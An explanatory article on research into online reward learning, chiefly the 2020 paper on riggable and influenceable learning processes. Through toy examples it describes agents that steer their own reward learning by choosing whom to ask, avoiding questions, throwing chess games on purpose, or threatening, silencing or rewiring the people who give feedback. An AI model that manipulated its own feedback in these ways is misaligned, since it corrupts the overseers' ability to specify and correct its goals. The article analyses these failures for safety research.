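# Agents that steer their own reward learning in toy settings

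## How an agent can learn its reward while acting

In online reward learning, an agent learns what its goal is while pursuing it. It may learn from a person's answers to its questions, from watching a person's behaviour, or from some other process that gives evidence about the goal. Online reward learning is a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. Usually a programmer writes the reward function, the rule that turns what happens into a number, beforehand, and the agent cannot alter it. When an agent learns the rule while acting, its actions affect the evidence it learns from, and some rules are easier to score well on than others.

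Programmers have good reason to want agents that learn their reward function, because writing one by hand can be very hard. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) compares it to designing a scoring system for a game. A designer usually begins with a proxy, a simple rule that seems roughly in line with what the user wants. The agent then finds a simple behaviour that scores highly but that nobody intended, the designer adds a clause to the rule, and the cycle repeats. Learning the reward function from people is an attempt to escape this cycle. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, the agent observes what a person does and infers a reward function that would explain it.

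### The basic terms

Armstrong and colleagues' running example is a child who is deciding between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor and asks a parent for advice. Asking is an action, and the reply is an observation. A history is the sequence of actions and observations so far. If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", the history is MB, where M is the question to the mother and B is the answer. In the simplest version, the episode is one question and one answer, so MB is a complete history. If the child were going to ask someone else afterwards, MB would be only a partial history.

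A policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action given the history. "Ask the mother" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin to decide which parent to ask". In a longer episode, a policy can depend on what has happened so far, for instance by asking the father only if the mother says "doctor".

An environment specifies how observations follow from actions, which here means what each parent would reply if the child asked. The child does not know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior, a probability for each environment it considers possible. Suppose it gives each of the four combinations of answers a probability of one quarter. If the mother says "banker", the child can rule out the two environments in which she says "doctor", and the other two rise to one half each. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, and so far it concerns only facts. With this prior, the child learns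 nothing about its father from its mother's answer.

The policy and the environment together determine the probability of each history. To calculate it, we multiply the probability that the policy picks the first action by the probability that the environment returns the first observation, and so on to the end of the history. If the child tosses a coin to decide whether to ask the mother, and she is certain to say "banker", then the history MB has probability ½ × 1 = ½. If the environment is uncertain, we average these products over the possible environments, weighted by the prior.

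In this setting, a reward function assigns a number to each complete history. Reinforcement learning more often gives reward at each step, but Armstrong and colleagues score the whole episode because this makes the results easier to see. They say the results also hold for step-by-step rewards.

### Learning first, or learning on the job

An agent's reward learning can often be kept separate from its acting. A page on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, describes the usual order, in which an expert first demonstrates some behaviour and an agent then carries it out. The agent starts maximising only after the demonstration has ended, so its actions cannot change what the expert showed.

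The same page still gives a reason to mix the phases, because people would like an AI system to ask its users when it is uncertain. Armstrong and colleagues add that a person who stays involved can correct a faulty reward function as the agent discovers exploits in it, which is impossible if the learning phase ends before the exploits appear.

When an agent learns its reward while acting, feedback is evidence about the right reward function and also determines how the agent's actions will score. This causes a problem when those actions can affect the feedback. An agent that plans well will take account of everything that raises its score, including its influence on the feedback, even if it has no wish to deceive.

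In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that learning values is unlike learning facts because the agent already has values when it learns new ones. A designer can't avoid this by starting the agent with no values, since it would then have no motive to do anything, including learn. Armstrong also listed ways a capable agent could steer a simple question-and-answer scheme. It could choose whom to ask, wait until the respondent was tired, use ambiguous wording or ask leading questions. In extreme cases, it could threaten the respondent, or take over the channel and supply the answers itself.

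The effect can also appear in unexpected places. Armstrong and colleagues describe an algorithm that has to ask a user for a secret password and indirectly earns reward when the user types it correctly, which gives the algorithm an incentive to tell the user the password.

### The learning process and its value

Armstrong and colleagues call the rule that connects experience to goals a learning process and write it ρ (the Greek letter rho). It is a set of conditional probabilities:

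P(R | h, ρ)

Here h is a complete history, R is a reward function, and the expression is the probability that R is the right one given that the episode's history is h. The designer fixes ρ in advance. Under the child's ρ, the banker reward function R_B has probability 1 if either parent says "banker", and the doctor reward function R_D has probability 1 if either parent says "doctor". The parents always give a definite answer, and one answer is enough to determine the reward function.

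The definition is deliberately broad and includes processes that few people would call learning. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a blog post that introduces the 2020 paper, gives the example of a flipped coin on a rock, which the agent can look at in an hour. The agent starts with even odds on heads and tails and will update on what it last saw. If it only looks at the coin, this looks like a normal case of updating a prior on evidence. But it can also pick the coin up and set it down heads, which makes its last observation heads. The same ρ covers both courses of action. The post acknowledges that one might reserve the word "learning" for better-behaved processes, but keeps the broad usage because people generally count "ask your programmer" as learning.

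The definition applies ρ only to complete histories because, partway through a history, the probability of R_B may depend on what the agent does next. If the agent can turn the coin over, for example, the probability of heads is not well defined until we know the agent's policy.

Given ρ, one can say how good a policy is. With ξ (xi) for the prior and π for the policy, the value at the start of an episode is

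V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) × Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R(h)

It is a sum over all complete histories. Each term multiplies the probability that the policy leads to a history by the expected reward for that history. The expected reward averages the values that the reward functions give to the history, weighted by the probabilities ρ assigns to those functions given that same history.

The inner sum, which matters most for what follows, scores each history by the reward functions with which it ends. The formula has no fixed standard for all histories, such as the agent's initial opinion or a "true" reward function. It may therefore score two histories by different rules, yet it compares the scores as if they were on the same scale.

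### The parent example in numbers

Armstrong and colleagues assume that banking yields reward more easily than medicine, so R_B is worth 10 and R_D is worth 1 on every history. The agent can ask the mother (M) or the father (F), and the answer is either "banker" (B) or "doctor" (D), which gives four possible histories: MB, MD, FB and FD. The four environments are named after the answers the parents would give, with the mother's first. In BD, for example, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor".

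Suppose the child knows that it is in BD. If it asks the mother, the only possible history is MB. For that history ρ gives R_B probability 1, and R_B gives MB a score of 10, so the value of M is 10. If it asks the father, the only possible history is FD. There ρ gives R_D probability 1, R_D gives FD a score of 1, and the value of F is 1. A child that tosses a coin gets ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5. The best policy is to ask the mother. The same calculation for each environment gives:

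| Environment | Mother would say | Father would say | Value of M | Value of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BB | banker | banker | 10 | 10 |
| BD | banker | doctor | 10 | 1 |
| DB | doctor | banker | 1 | 10 |
| DD | doctor | doctor | 1 | 1 |

In BD, asking either parent is worth 10 under R_B and 1 under R_D, so neither reward function alone favours one over the other. The whole gap of 9 between M and F arises because the choice of parent determines which function applies. In the 2020 paper's terms, ρ is riggable in BD, meaning that the agent's choice of policy can change the expected result of the learning process.

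Armstrong and colleagues also show that one can fold the inner sum into a single reward function, which assigns each history its average score under ρ. For the child, this function gives 10 for MB and FB and 1 for MD and FD. A child that learns its career from its parents and maximises as it learns is therefore indistinguishable from a child whose one fixed goal is to hear the word "banker", so the feedback has become a target. They note that nobody can deduce from the combined function alone whether ρ is riggable, which is why the paper criticises learning processes and not agents.

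The example assumes that the agent knows ρ and all the relevant probabilities, and only has to choose a policy. An agent without that knowledge could not plan to obtain a particular answer, but it might drift towards one by trial and error. The paper includes a small grid version in which agents learn this way.

### Where the problem comes from

The idea of an agent that learns its goal is older than the worry that it might steer that learning. *Learning what to value* (Dewey, 2011) proposed "value learners", agents that learn and maximise an unknown utility function, provided that the designer specifies what counts as evidence about it. A utility function is decision theory's counterpart of a reward function. The blog post *Cake, or death!* had described a problem with such agents by October 2012, and Armstrong's 2015 paper formalised it.

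An agent thinks two utility functions are equally likely to be right, one that counts cakes baked for people and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and before it acts it may ask its programmer, without penalty, which function is right. Suppose it judges its future actions by its current values, which weight the two functions equally. If it does not ask, it will cause three deaths, which it now rates at 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up baking a cake, which it now rates at 0.5, or causing three deaths, for an average of 1. So it does not ask. Armstrong calls this the naive problem and says Dewey's paper partly slips into the formulation that causes it.

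The fix is to rate each outcome by the values the agent would hold once it got there, as the 2020 value formula also does. One cake then counts for 1 and three deaths for 3, so asking is worth 2 on average, and the agent asks. A commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* suggested that the opposite might be safer: the agent would choose each action by its current estimate of the reward function and update only after seeing the result. That removes the motive to steer the update, but also the main reason to seek one. The naive problem shows how an agent may go wrong when it judges learning by the values it already has.

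The cure does not solve every problem either. Suppose the agent can predict that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, the odds stay even and three deaths are still worth 1.5. The agent therefore avoids the question, because the answer would commit it to the harder goal. Armstrong observes that if the agent could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would be very keen to have someone confirm "cake" and would give up some utility to make that happen.

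One reader of the original post thought this second problem came from a loose definition of "world". If a world specifies what would happen under each choice the agent might make, it already includes the programmer's answer, whether or not the agent asks for it, and the problem seems to go away. The environments in the 2020 paper are worlds of this kind. BD, for example, includes the father's answer even if the child never speaks to him. The problem remains because ρ depends on the history, which includes only the parent the child asked. The reader's suggestion works only if the reward function depends on the environment itself, through facts that the agent's actions do not change, which is roughly what the 2020 paper means by an uninfluenceable process.

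Armstrong and Jan Leike moved the problem into reinforcement learning with *Towards Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop paper at the 2016 NIPS machine-learning conference. Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, described it as a study of the incentives of an agent that tries to learn its reward function while maximising reward, with some ways to weaken its incentive to manipulate the learning. Four years later Armstrong and Leike, with Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg of DeepMind, published the framework used above in the proceedings of IJCAI, an international conference on artificial intelligence. They write in the abstract that an agent in this framework may push the learning in one direction, refuse to learn, "learn" what it already knows, or choose actions that are worse than others under every reward function it might end up with.

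## Riggable learning: the agent can push the result

A learning process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the process's expected result. Armstrong and colleagues define this precisely by averaging reward functions.

### Averaging reward functions

We can average two reward functions one history at a time. With the child's R_B and R_D, which pay 10 and 1, the even mixture ½R_B + ½R_D pays 5.5 on every history, and it is itself a reward function. After a complete history h, the expectation of a learning process ρ is the average of all the reward functions, weighted by the probabilities that ρ gives them:

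e_ρ(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R

The result is a reward function, not a score. After MB, for example, ρ gives R_B probability 1, so e_ρ(MB) is simply R_B.

Before the episode ends, the agent doesn't know which complete history it will get. So we average again, over the complete histories that a policy π might lead to from the history so far, h_m:

Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) × e_ρ(h)

The process ρ is unriggable for the prior ξ if, from any h_m, this average is the same for every policy, and riggable otherwise. A chance to steer that comes only late in an episode still makes the process riggable, because two policies that act alike until then and differently afterwards already have different averages at the start.

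If the child is certain of BD, where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the average is R_B when it asks the mother and R_D when it asks the father, so ρ fails the test. The child already knows both answers, so it learns nothing from either parent, and it picks its own reward function by choosing whom to ask.

Riggability depends on the prior as well as on ρ. If the same child were certain of BB, where both parents say "banker", either question would lead to R_B, and the same ρ would be unriggable. So a designer can't show that a learning process is unriggable without specifying what the agent believes about the world.

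### Conservation of expected evidence

The condition comes from a basic fact about probability. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gave that name to the rule that a person's average later confidence in a claim, taken over everything they might observe, must equal their confidence now. For a claim H and an observation E that may or may not occur,

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

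Suppose a scientist is 84% confident in a theory and thinks a test has an 80% chance of success. Success would raise her confidence to 90%, and failure would lower it to 60%. Her expected confidence after the test is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84, the same as before it. So nobody can devise a plan that they should expect to raise their own confidence in a fixed claim. Yudkowsky's example of people breaking this rule comes from Friedrich Spee's 1631 account of witch trials, in which accusers took both fear and lack of fear in prison as proof of guilt.

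An unriggable process obeys the same rule, with "R_B is the right reward function" in place of H. The child in BD breaks this rule because it can expect to end up certain of R_B if it plans to ask its mother, and certain of R_D if it plans to ask its father. Its current probability for R_B can't equal the expected final probability under both plans.

In 2018 Armstrong wrote two blog posts under the title *Reward function learning*. The one about the learning process splits unriggability into two requirements. The agent's current probabilities must equal the average of its later ones, and they must not depend on its policy. A riggable process can meet one of these but not both. If the child's plans settle its opinion, a child who intends to ask its mother is already certain of R_B. Its opinion never drifts predictably, but it depends on the child's policy. If we instead ignore the child's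 plans and keep the odds even until it asks, its opinion depends only on its history, but the child can predict which way that opinion will move.

With an unriggable ρ, this conflict disappears. The average is the same for every policy, so even partway through an episode, we can say what the agent currently expects its reward function to be without knowing what it will do next.

A commenter on the post thought that a well-designed agent would avoid the problem by asking whichever question it expected to be most informative, so it would have no reason to ask a person whose answer it already knew. Armstrong replied that the problem arises when a designer programs the agent to ask a human in order to have a course of action endorsed, and not because it needs information. The child in BD already knows what its mother will say, but R_B gets probability 1 only once she says it.

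### A coin, two guards and a password

A small change can make a learning process riggable, as the example of the coin on the rock shows. In the version in *Learning and manipulating learning*, someone has already tossed the coin, but the agent has not seen it. The agent should follow the reward function R_H if the coin shows heads and R_T if it shows tails.

| Action | Probability of R_H afterwards | Average reward function |
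|---|---|---|
| Look at the coin | 1 or 0, equally likely | ½R_H + ½R_T |
| Don't look | ½ | ½R_H + ½R_T |
| Set it to heads | 1 | R_H |
| Set it to tails | 0 | R_T |

If the agent can only choose whether to look at the coin, the process is unriggable. Looking removes its uncertainty, reducing the variance from ¼ to 0, but doesn't change the average. So the agent can choose how much it learns but not in which direction. If it can also set the coin, the process is riggable.

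The same post describes a riggable process that sounds much more reasonable. An AI system wants to find out whether people prefer cake or death, and it can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. Its designer tells it to work out carefully which guard is truthful and, once it is 99% sure, to ask that guard and accept the answer. Suppose the system is 98% confident that the red guard is truthful, expects him to say "cake", and would find "death" much easier to maximise. It does best to stop investigating, because one more piece of evidence could commit it to cake. A more powerful system might instead take control of the truthful guard and force him to answer "death". It could take its time, since its reward function can't change until its confidence reaches 99%.

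The password example that Armstrong and colleagues mention is similar. A bot runs an internet forum and earns reward for letting users into a restricted area if they have the right to enter. It checks this by asking for a password. At first, the bot can send only a fixed request for the password, which may prompt users to type what they know but can't change what they know. If the bot can send any message it likes, it can tell every user the password, wait for them to type it, and let them in. The test worked until the bot could give the password away, though one could still blame the test, since knowing a password is only a stand-in for having the owner's permission.

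### The robot with levers

Armstrong's most detailed example in the 2018 posts is a household robot that can specialise in cooking or washing and does not yet know which job it has. In *Reward function learning*, the post about how such an agent values its plans, the robot starts in a central square, with two uncooked pizzas one square to the north and a mud splatter one square to the south. It cooks the pizzas or cleans the mud as soon as it enters their square. A lever one square to the west sets its reward function to washing, and a lever two squares to the east sets it to cooking. Until the robot reaches a lever, the two jobs are equally likely. It can end the episode at any time by walking into a wall.

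The cooking function R_c gives a reward of ½ for each pizza cooked, and the washing function R_w gives ½ for each splatter cleaned. Both deduct 1/20 for each turn the robot is still active. If the robot's reward function were simply R_c, it would go north, cook both pizzas and stop, for a total reward of 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

A robot that maximises the value formula from the previous section instead goes north and cooks, walks back, continues to the cooking lever and then stops, for a value of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The trip to the lever produces no food, but it ensures that R_c scores the cooking already done.

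| Plan | Score under R_c | Score under R_w | Value under the robot's own learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook, then stop | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Cook, go to the cooking lever, then stop | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.80 |

The first plan leaves the odds even, so its value is 0.45, the average of 0.95 and −0.05. The second makes R_c certain, so its value is 0.80. Yet under both reward functions, the robot does 0.15 worse with the second plan than if it had cooked and stopped.

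The levers also interfere with ordinary training methods such as Q-learning, in which an agent updates its estimate of an action's value after each step, using the reward it has just received. When the robot cooks the pizzas, the odds are still even, so that step appears to be worth ½ × 1 − 0.05 = 0.45. If the robot later reaches the cooking lever, the same step turns out to be worth 0.95. Armstrong concludes that such an agent has to wait until the end of the episode to judge any of its actions.

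Armstrong also tried changing the sum that the robot maximises. If the robot counts only future rewards, it starts with the same plan, but after it cooks and returns to the centre, the cooking lever no longer helps it, because the reward for the pizzas no longer counts. One of the plans that then looks best is to go to the washing lever and clean up the mud. If the robot follows that plan, it ends the episode with R_w as its reward function and a total of 0.25. If the robot instead scores each step by the reward function in force at that step, it goes to the cooking lever, cooks, goes to the washing lever and washes. This takes ten moves and earns 1.05, more than it could get from R_c or R_w alone.

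In *Reward function learning*, Armstrong removes the levers and puts the robot's owner in the square where the cooking lever had been. The owner has already decided which job the robot should do. The robot starts out considering the two jobs equally likely, and it can go and ask. Asking tells the robot which job to do, but on average it does not favour either one, so the process is unriggable.

### Sacrificing reward with certainty

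The lever robot does worse than it could have done, whichever job turns out to be the right one. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. One policy sacrifices reward with certainty relative to another if, from the same history, its best possible outcome scores lower than the other policy's worst possible outcome under every reward function that ρ might select. A policy that does worse only on average, or that does better under even one of the reward functions, does not meet this definition.

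The parent example needs one change to show the same thing. The child is certain of BD, and asking the mother now lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions, perhaps because she lives further away.

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Score under R_B | 9 | 10 |
| Score under R_D | 0 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 in both rows, but the child compares scores from different rows. Asking the mother would give it R_B and a score of 9, while asking the father would give it R_D and a score of 1. So it asks the mother, and would do so as long as the penalty for asking her was below 9. In the gridworld version, an agent makes a similar needless trip to its mother.

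### Why unriggable processes avoid the sacrifice

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never sacrifices reward with certainty if it chooses the policy with the highest value. Two reward functions, R_1 and R_2, are enough to illustrate the idea of the proof.

Suppose a good policy always scores at least 6 under R_1 and at least 3 under R_2, while a poor one never scores more than 4 under R_1 or more than 1 under R_2. With cut-offs of 5 for R_1 and 2 for R_2, the good policy scores above the cut-off and the poor one below it, whichever function the agent learns. If ρ is unriggable and the average reward function is ½R_1 + ½R_2, both policies lead to R_1 half the time, so the average cut-off is 3.5 for both. The good policy therefore has a value above 3.5 and the poor one a value below it, so the agent will not choose the poor policy.

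If ρ is riggable, the policies may lead to the two functions with different probabilities, and the argument fails. Suppose the poor policy always leads to R_1 and the good one always leads to R_2. The poor policy might then score 4 and the good one 3, so the agent would choose the poor one.

Armstrong and colleagues state the result for any number of reward functions, but it has an exception. Their proof assumes that the cut-offs can be averaged consistently, and this can fail with four functions. An example is an agent that goes left or right and then sees a fair coin land, where each of the four possible histories selects a different reward function.

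| Reward function | Selected by | Left, heads | Left, tails | Right, heads | Right, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R_1 | left, heads | 0 | 10 | −1 | −1 |
| R_2 | left, tails | 10 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| R_3 | right, heads | 5 | 5 | 4 | −6 |
| R_4 | right, tails | 5 | 5 | −6 | 4 |

The average of R_1 and R_2 is the same function as the average of R_3 and R_4, since both give 5 on the left and −1 on the right. So the process is unriggable by the definition. The agent goes right because it always scores 4 there and always scores 0 on the left. But all four reward functions give more on the left, whichever way the coin lands. The result does hold if each reward function has the same probability under every policy, and not just if the average reward function is the same. With two different reward functions, as in the parent and lever examples, the average determines the probabilities, so this exception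 can't arise.

### Every riggable process can be made to do it

Conversely, Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every riggable learning process, the reward functions can be relabelled so that the agent's best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another and keeps the probabilities the same. If R_B has probability 1 after MB, its replacement also has probability 1 after MB. The relabelling must also preserve mixtures, so that an even mixture of two functions becomes an even mixture of their replacements.

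To see how the proof works, take the child in BD and replace the two career functions with the following:

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Function the child learns if it asks the mother | 1 | 2 |
| Function the child learns if it asks the father | −1 | 0 |

Both reward functions give exactly 1 more for asking the father than for asking the mother. The child still asks the mother, because it would then learn the first function and get a reward of 1. If it asked the father, it would learn the second function and get 0.

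The same construction works when the agent has only a slight influence. Suppose asking the mother leads to R_B with probability 0.6 and R_D with probability 0.4, and asking the father reverses these odds. Let the replacement for R_B give a reward of 5 for asking the mother and 6 for asking the father, and let the replacement for R_D give −5 and −4. The expected reward is then 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 for asking the mother and 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 4 = 0 for asking the father. The child again asks the mother, although asking the father gives 1 more under both functions. When the agent has less influence, the two functions must differ more.

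For longer episodes, the proof uses the last point at which the agent can still shift the average reward function. No later action can change the average, so only the agent's action at that point matters. The new reward functions assign the two critical actions the rewards in the table and assign 0 to every history that includes neither. The agent therefore does all it can to reach that point and takes the worse action there.

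The theorem does not show that a riggable process will behave badly with the reward functions it actually has. In the original parent example, with no penalty for asking, the child in BD still steers itself towards banking, but it sacrifices nothing because asking the father would be no better under either function. If the penalty of 1 applied to asking the father, asking the mother would be better under both functions. Armstrong and colleagues chose the relabelled functions to produce the failure, and the theorem does not estimate how often the functions a designer would use lead to it.

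Still, a designer who wants an agent to learn its reward function usually can't list the candidates in advance and check them for the pattern. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. In *Reward function learning*, Armstrong said that people might accept a little rigging in exchange for other good qualities, and that researchers should look for ways to measure and limit it. The 2020 paper leaves open whether people could still correct an "almost unriggable" process while the agent is running.

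## Unriggable but influenceable learning

An agent that cannot change the average result of its learning may still be able to choose the result it gets in a particular case. Suppose the child gives each of the four environments a probability of ¼. It hears "banker" in BB and BD if it asks its mother, and in BB and DB if it asks its father. Either way, R_B has probability ½, so the average reward function is ½R_B + ½R_D and the process is unriggable. Each question is worth 5.5.

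The choice of parent still determines the child's career in two of the four environments. In BD the child becomes a banker if it asks its mother and a doctor if it asks its father, and in DB the reverse happens. These two cases cancel out in the average only because the child considers them equally likely. Armstrong and colleagues prove by contradiction that the process is influenceable. If it were not, both careers would have to be the right one in BD.

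In this example, influence doesn't help the child, because the child can't tell BD from DB. Influence helps when one option takes less effort than another, or when influence gives the agent a goal that is easier to achieve in its situation.

### Reversing the goal in chess

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with an agent about to play chess. A coin decides which side it plays. On heads, it plays white and its reward function gives 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. On tails, it plays black and its reward function is 1 minus the one for white. Before the coin lands, the agent can take an action that swaps the two reward functions without swapping the sides.

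| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent does nothing | Plays white, should make white win | Plays black, should stop white winning |
| Agent swaps the goals | Plays white, should stop white winning | Plays black, should make white win |

Each goal comes up half the time in both rows, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that swaps the goals only has to lose, and losing a competitive game on purpose is much easier than winning it. Suppose the agent wins 30% of its games when it tries to win, can lose 95% of them when it tries to lose, and never draws. Swapping the goals then raises its value from 0.3 to 0.95, but the agent does the opposite of what the designer wanted.

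The average reward function doesn't capture this because it reflects only how often each goal comes up, not which side the agent is playing. The value formula scores each game by the goal that applies in that game, so the result depends heavily on which goal goes with which side. The guarantee that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty doesn't help either, because the two chess functions always add up to 1, so no game can score higher than another under both.

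Armstrong had described a similar problem in 2014, in *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*. An agent thinks cake and death are equally likely to be the right goal, and it has one chance to produce a cake or a death, each worth 1 under its own utility function. One task always succeeds and the other succeeds one time in ten, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If it picks at random, it succeeds with probability 0.55, and since the goal it picks has even odds of being the right one, its expected utility is 0.275.

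Then someone whose judgement the agent trusts says that "the true morality is the hard task". The odds of cake and death are still even, so the statement hasn't moved the agent's values in either direction. Yet the agent can now expect at most 0.1, even if it learns everything else. It would have been better off avoiding the conversation or silencing the speaker.

One reader objected that an agent gains nothing by avoiding bad news. If a task is worth 0.1, getting rid of the messenger doesn't make it worth more. That is true of an agent with a fixed goal, but Armstrong replied that the goal of the agent in question changes with what it hears, and that no rule ties the goal to the facts about difficulty unless the designer adds one.

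Armstrong suggested a rule that applies the condition on expected probabilities to combined statements as well as to simple ones like "cake is the right goal". A combined statement joins claims about the right goal to facts that the agent's actions don't affect, for example "either cake is right and hard, or death is right and hard". Its expected probability would have to be the same whether or not the agent listened. The chess agent would also violate the rule, because the statement "the agent's goal matches its side" has probability 1 if the agent does nothing and 0 if it swaps the goals. Armstrong felt that the rule was sufficient but did not prove it, and he said he had felt the same about the simpler condition.

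### Cheaper ways to get an answer

Influence also lets an agent save effort. Suppose the household robot learns its job from people instead of levers. An adult two squares to the east knows which job the robot should do, while an infant one square to the west answers at random. The robot considers all four combinations of answers equally likely and accepts the first answer it hears. Cooking and washing are equally likely whichever person it asks, so the process is unriggable.

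The rewards and the penalty of 1/20 per turn come from the lever example in *Reward function learning the value function*. Asking the infant and then doing the job takes three turns, so it is worth ½ × 0.85 + ½ × 0.35 = 0.6. Asking the adult first takes five turns, so it is worth ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.5. The robot therefore prefers asking the infant to asking the adult.

When scored by what the adult wanted, following the infant's advice is worth (0.85 + 0.35 − 0.15 − 0.15) / 4 = 0.225, less than half as much as asking the adult. This is because the advice sends the robot to the wrong job half the time, for a total reward of −0.15. The same thing happens in the gridworld version of the parent example, where the father is nearer than the mother.

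*Uninfluenceable agents* traces the problem with unriggable but influenceable learning to agents that randomise their own preferences, as a kind of artificial learning, when the real learning is slow or incomplete. In its example, the agent can wait for a human to confirm the right reward function or pick one at random itself, and each function is equally likely either way.

An example shows why picking at random is attractive. Suppose the agent has time for one task, which earns 10 if it matches the reward function and 0 if it doesn't, and the agent loses 1 by waiting for the human.

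| Plan | If ρ accepts only the human's answer | If ρ also accepts a random pick |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once, without an answer | 5 | 5 |
| Wait for the human | 9 | 9 |
| Pick a function at random, then act | 5 | 10 |

In the right-hand column, the random pick is worth as much to the agent as an instant, free answer from the human, even though it carries no information about what the human wants. The designer can prevent this by having ρ ignore the random pick, as in the middle column, where the agent's best choice is to wait.

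An agent can also randomise the people it learns from. *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (Armstrong, 2016) lists several actions that pass the test on averages. An AI system that learns from people's answers could refrain from asking, ask casually or ask emphatically. It could also build a robot that randomly rewires people to answer one way or the other, or one that predicts their answers and rewires them to say the opposite.

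The robot that reverses people's answers avoids rigging the result only when both answers are equally likely. If people were 70% likely to say "cake", reversing their answers would cut that to 30%, which is rigging. Random rewiring can avoid this whatever the odds, since the system could build a robot that still makes people say "cake" 70% of the time. A comment under *The best value indifference method so far* describes unbiased influence as replacing one chance event with another that has the same mean.

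### A test for two parents

In the parent example, a short calculation separates the two kinds of steering. The probability that the child learns R_B is

P(R_B | ask the mother) = P(BB) + P(BD)

P(R_B | ask the father) = P(BB) + P(DB)

The difference between the two parents' probabilities is P(BD) − P(DB). A child that tosses a coin to choose a parent gets a probability between the two, so the process is unriggable exactly when P(BD) = P(DB). The choice of parent affects the answer only if the parents disagree, which has probability P(BD) + P(DB). Influence therefore disappears only when P(BD) and P(DB) are both zero, because the parents then always agree and asking either one tells the child which career they have in mind.

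This test also applies to the two guards in *Learning and manipulating learning*, one of whom always lies. Besides the riggable plan of first finding the truthful guard, the post considers immediately asking a random guard and accepting the answer, which it calls a proper learning process. That is right if chance, not the AI system, picks the guard. But if the system picks, its choice always decides the result, because the guards always give opposite answers. The process is then influenceable in every environment, and it is unriggable only while the system thinks each guard is equally likely to say "cake".

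### What a diary does to the odds

When two parents may disagree, the two possible disagreements are rarely equally likely, and even when they are, new information can easily change that. Suppose the child starts with a probability of ¼ on each environment and then finds its mother's diary, which suggests that she favours banking. The probabilities become 0.4 each for BB and BD, and 0.1 each for DB and DD.

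The mother now says "banker" with probability 0.8, so asking her is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2. The diary contains nothing about the father, who still says "banker" with probability 0.5, so asking him is worth 5.5. The child asks its mother because it expects her to give it the easier career. The process has become riggable, although ρ is unchanged and everything the child learned is true.

If the child can choose whether to read the diary, the process is riggable from the start. Suppose the diary is equally likely to favour banking or medicine, and equally informative either way. If it favours medicine, asking the mother is worth only 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8, so the child asks its father instead, which is worth 5.5. Reading the diary first and then choosing a parent is worth ½ × 8.2 + ½ × 5.5 = 6.85, compared with 5.5 for asking straight away. This strategy also raises the probability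 of R_B from 0.5 to 0.65.

The child does not have this opportunity when the parents always agree. If BB and DD each start with probability ½, a diary that favours banking changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, and asking either parent is worth 8.2. If the diary favours medicine, asking either is worth 2.8. The average is 5.5, the same as without the diary.

| The child's prior | Gap in P(R_B) between the parents | Chance that the choice of parent decides the career |
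|---|---|---|
| Certain of BD | 1 | 1 |
| ¼ on each environment | 0 | ½ |
| ¼ on each, then a diary that favours banking | 0.3 | ½ |
| ½ on BB and ½ on DD | 0 | 0 |

The diary changes the gap but leaves the chance of disagreement at ½. Learning from a letter only that the parents disagree would leave the gap unchanged. The probabilities of BD and DB would become ½ each, and the process would remain unriggable, but the choice of parent would then always decide the career. Unless something ties the two parents' answers together, the process would stay unriggable like this only by coincidence. *Uninfluenceable agents* accordingly describes an uninfluenceable process as one that is unriggable given any background information about the universe.

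### Average and individual effects

Statisticians make a similar distinction when they study treatments. If a drug helps half of the patients who take it and harms the other half by the same amount, its average effect is zero, though it affects every patient. *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, May 2020) compares the 2020 paper's framework with a similar one by the researchers Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter. In a comment, the researcher Ryan Carey guessed that an uninfluenceable process is like a treatment with no individual effect, and that "riggability" corresponds to a zero average effect. He must have meant unriggability, since a riggable process is one whose average the agent can change.

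In the parent example, the environments correspond to the patients, and the treatment is asking the mother instead of the father. The effect on whether the child learns R_B is 0 in BB and DD, +1 in BD and −1 in DB. With probability ¼ on each environment, the average effect is 0. After the diary, the average is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, which is the gap in the table.

The chess case fits too, with swapping the goals as the treatment and the two ways the coin can land as the patients. On heads, swapping takes away the agent's goal of making white win, and on tails it gives the agent that goal. The effects are −1 and +1, which average to zero, even though the swap changes the agent's goal in every game. This assumes that the coin would have landed the same way if the agent had not swapped the goals. Without that assumption, we can compare the odds of each goal with and without the swap, but we can't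 say definitely what the swap changed in a particular game.

Carey's comparison works only if it measures the agent's effect on which reward function is right, and not on how confident the agent is about it. For the agent that can look at a tossed coin but can't touch it, looking changes the probability of R_H by +½ if the coin shows heads and by −½ if it shows tails. Those individual effects average to zero, just as in chess, but this agent isn't steering anything, because the toss had already determined the right reward function before the agent looked. To use the comparison, a designer has to say which reward function is right in each environment, whatever the agent does there.

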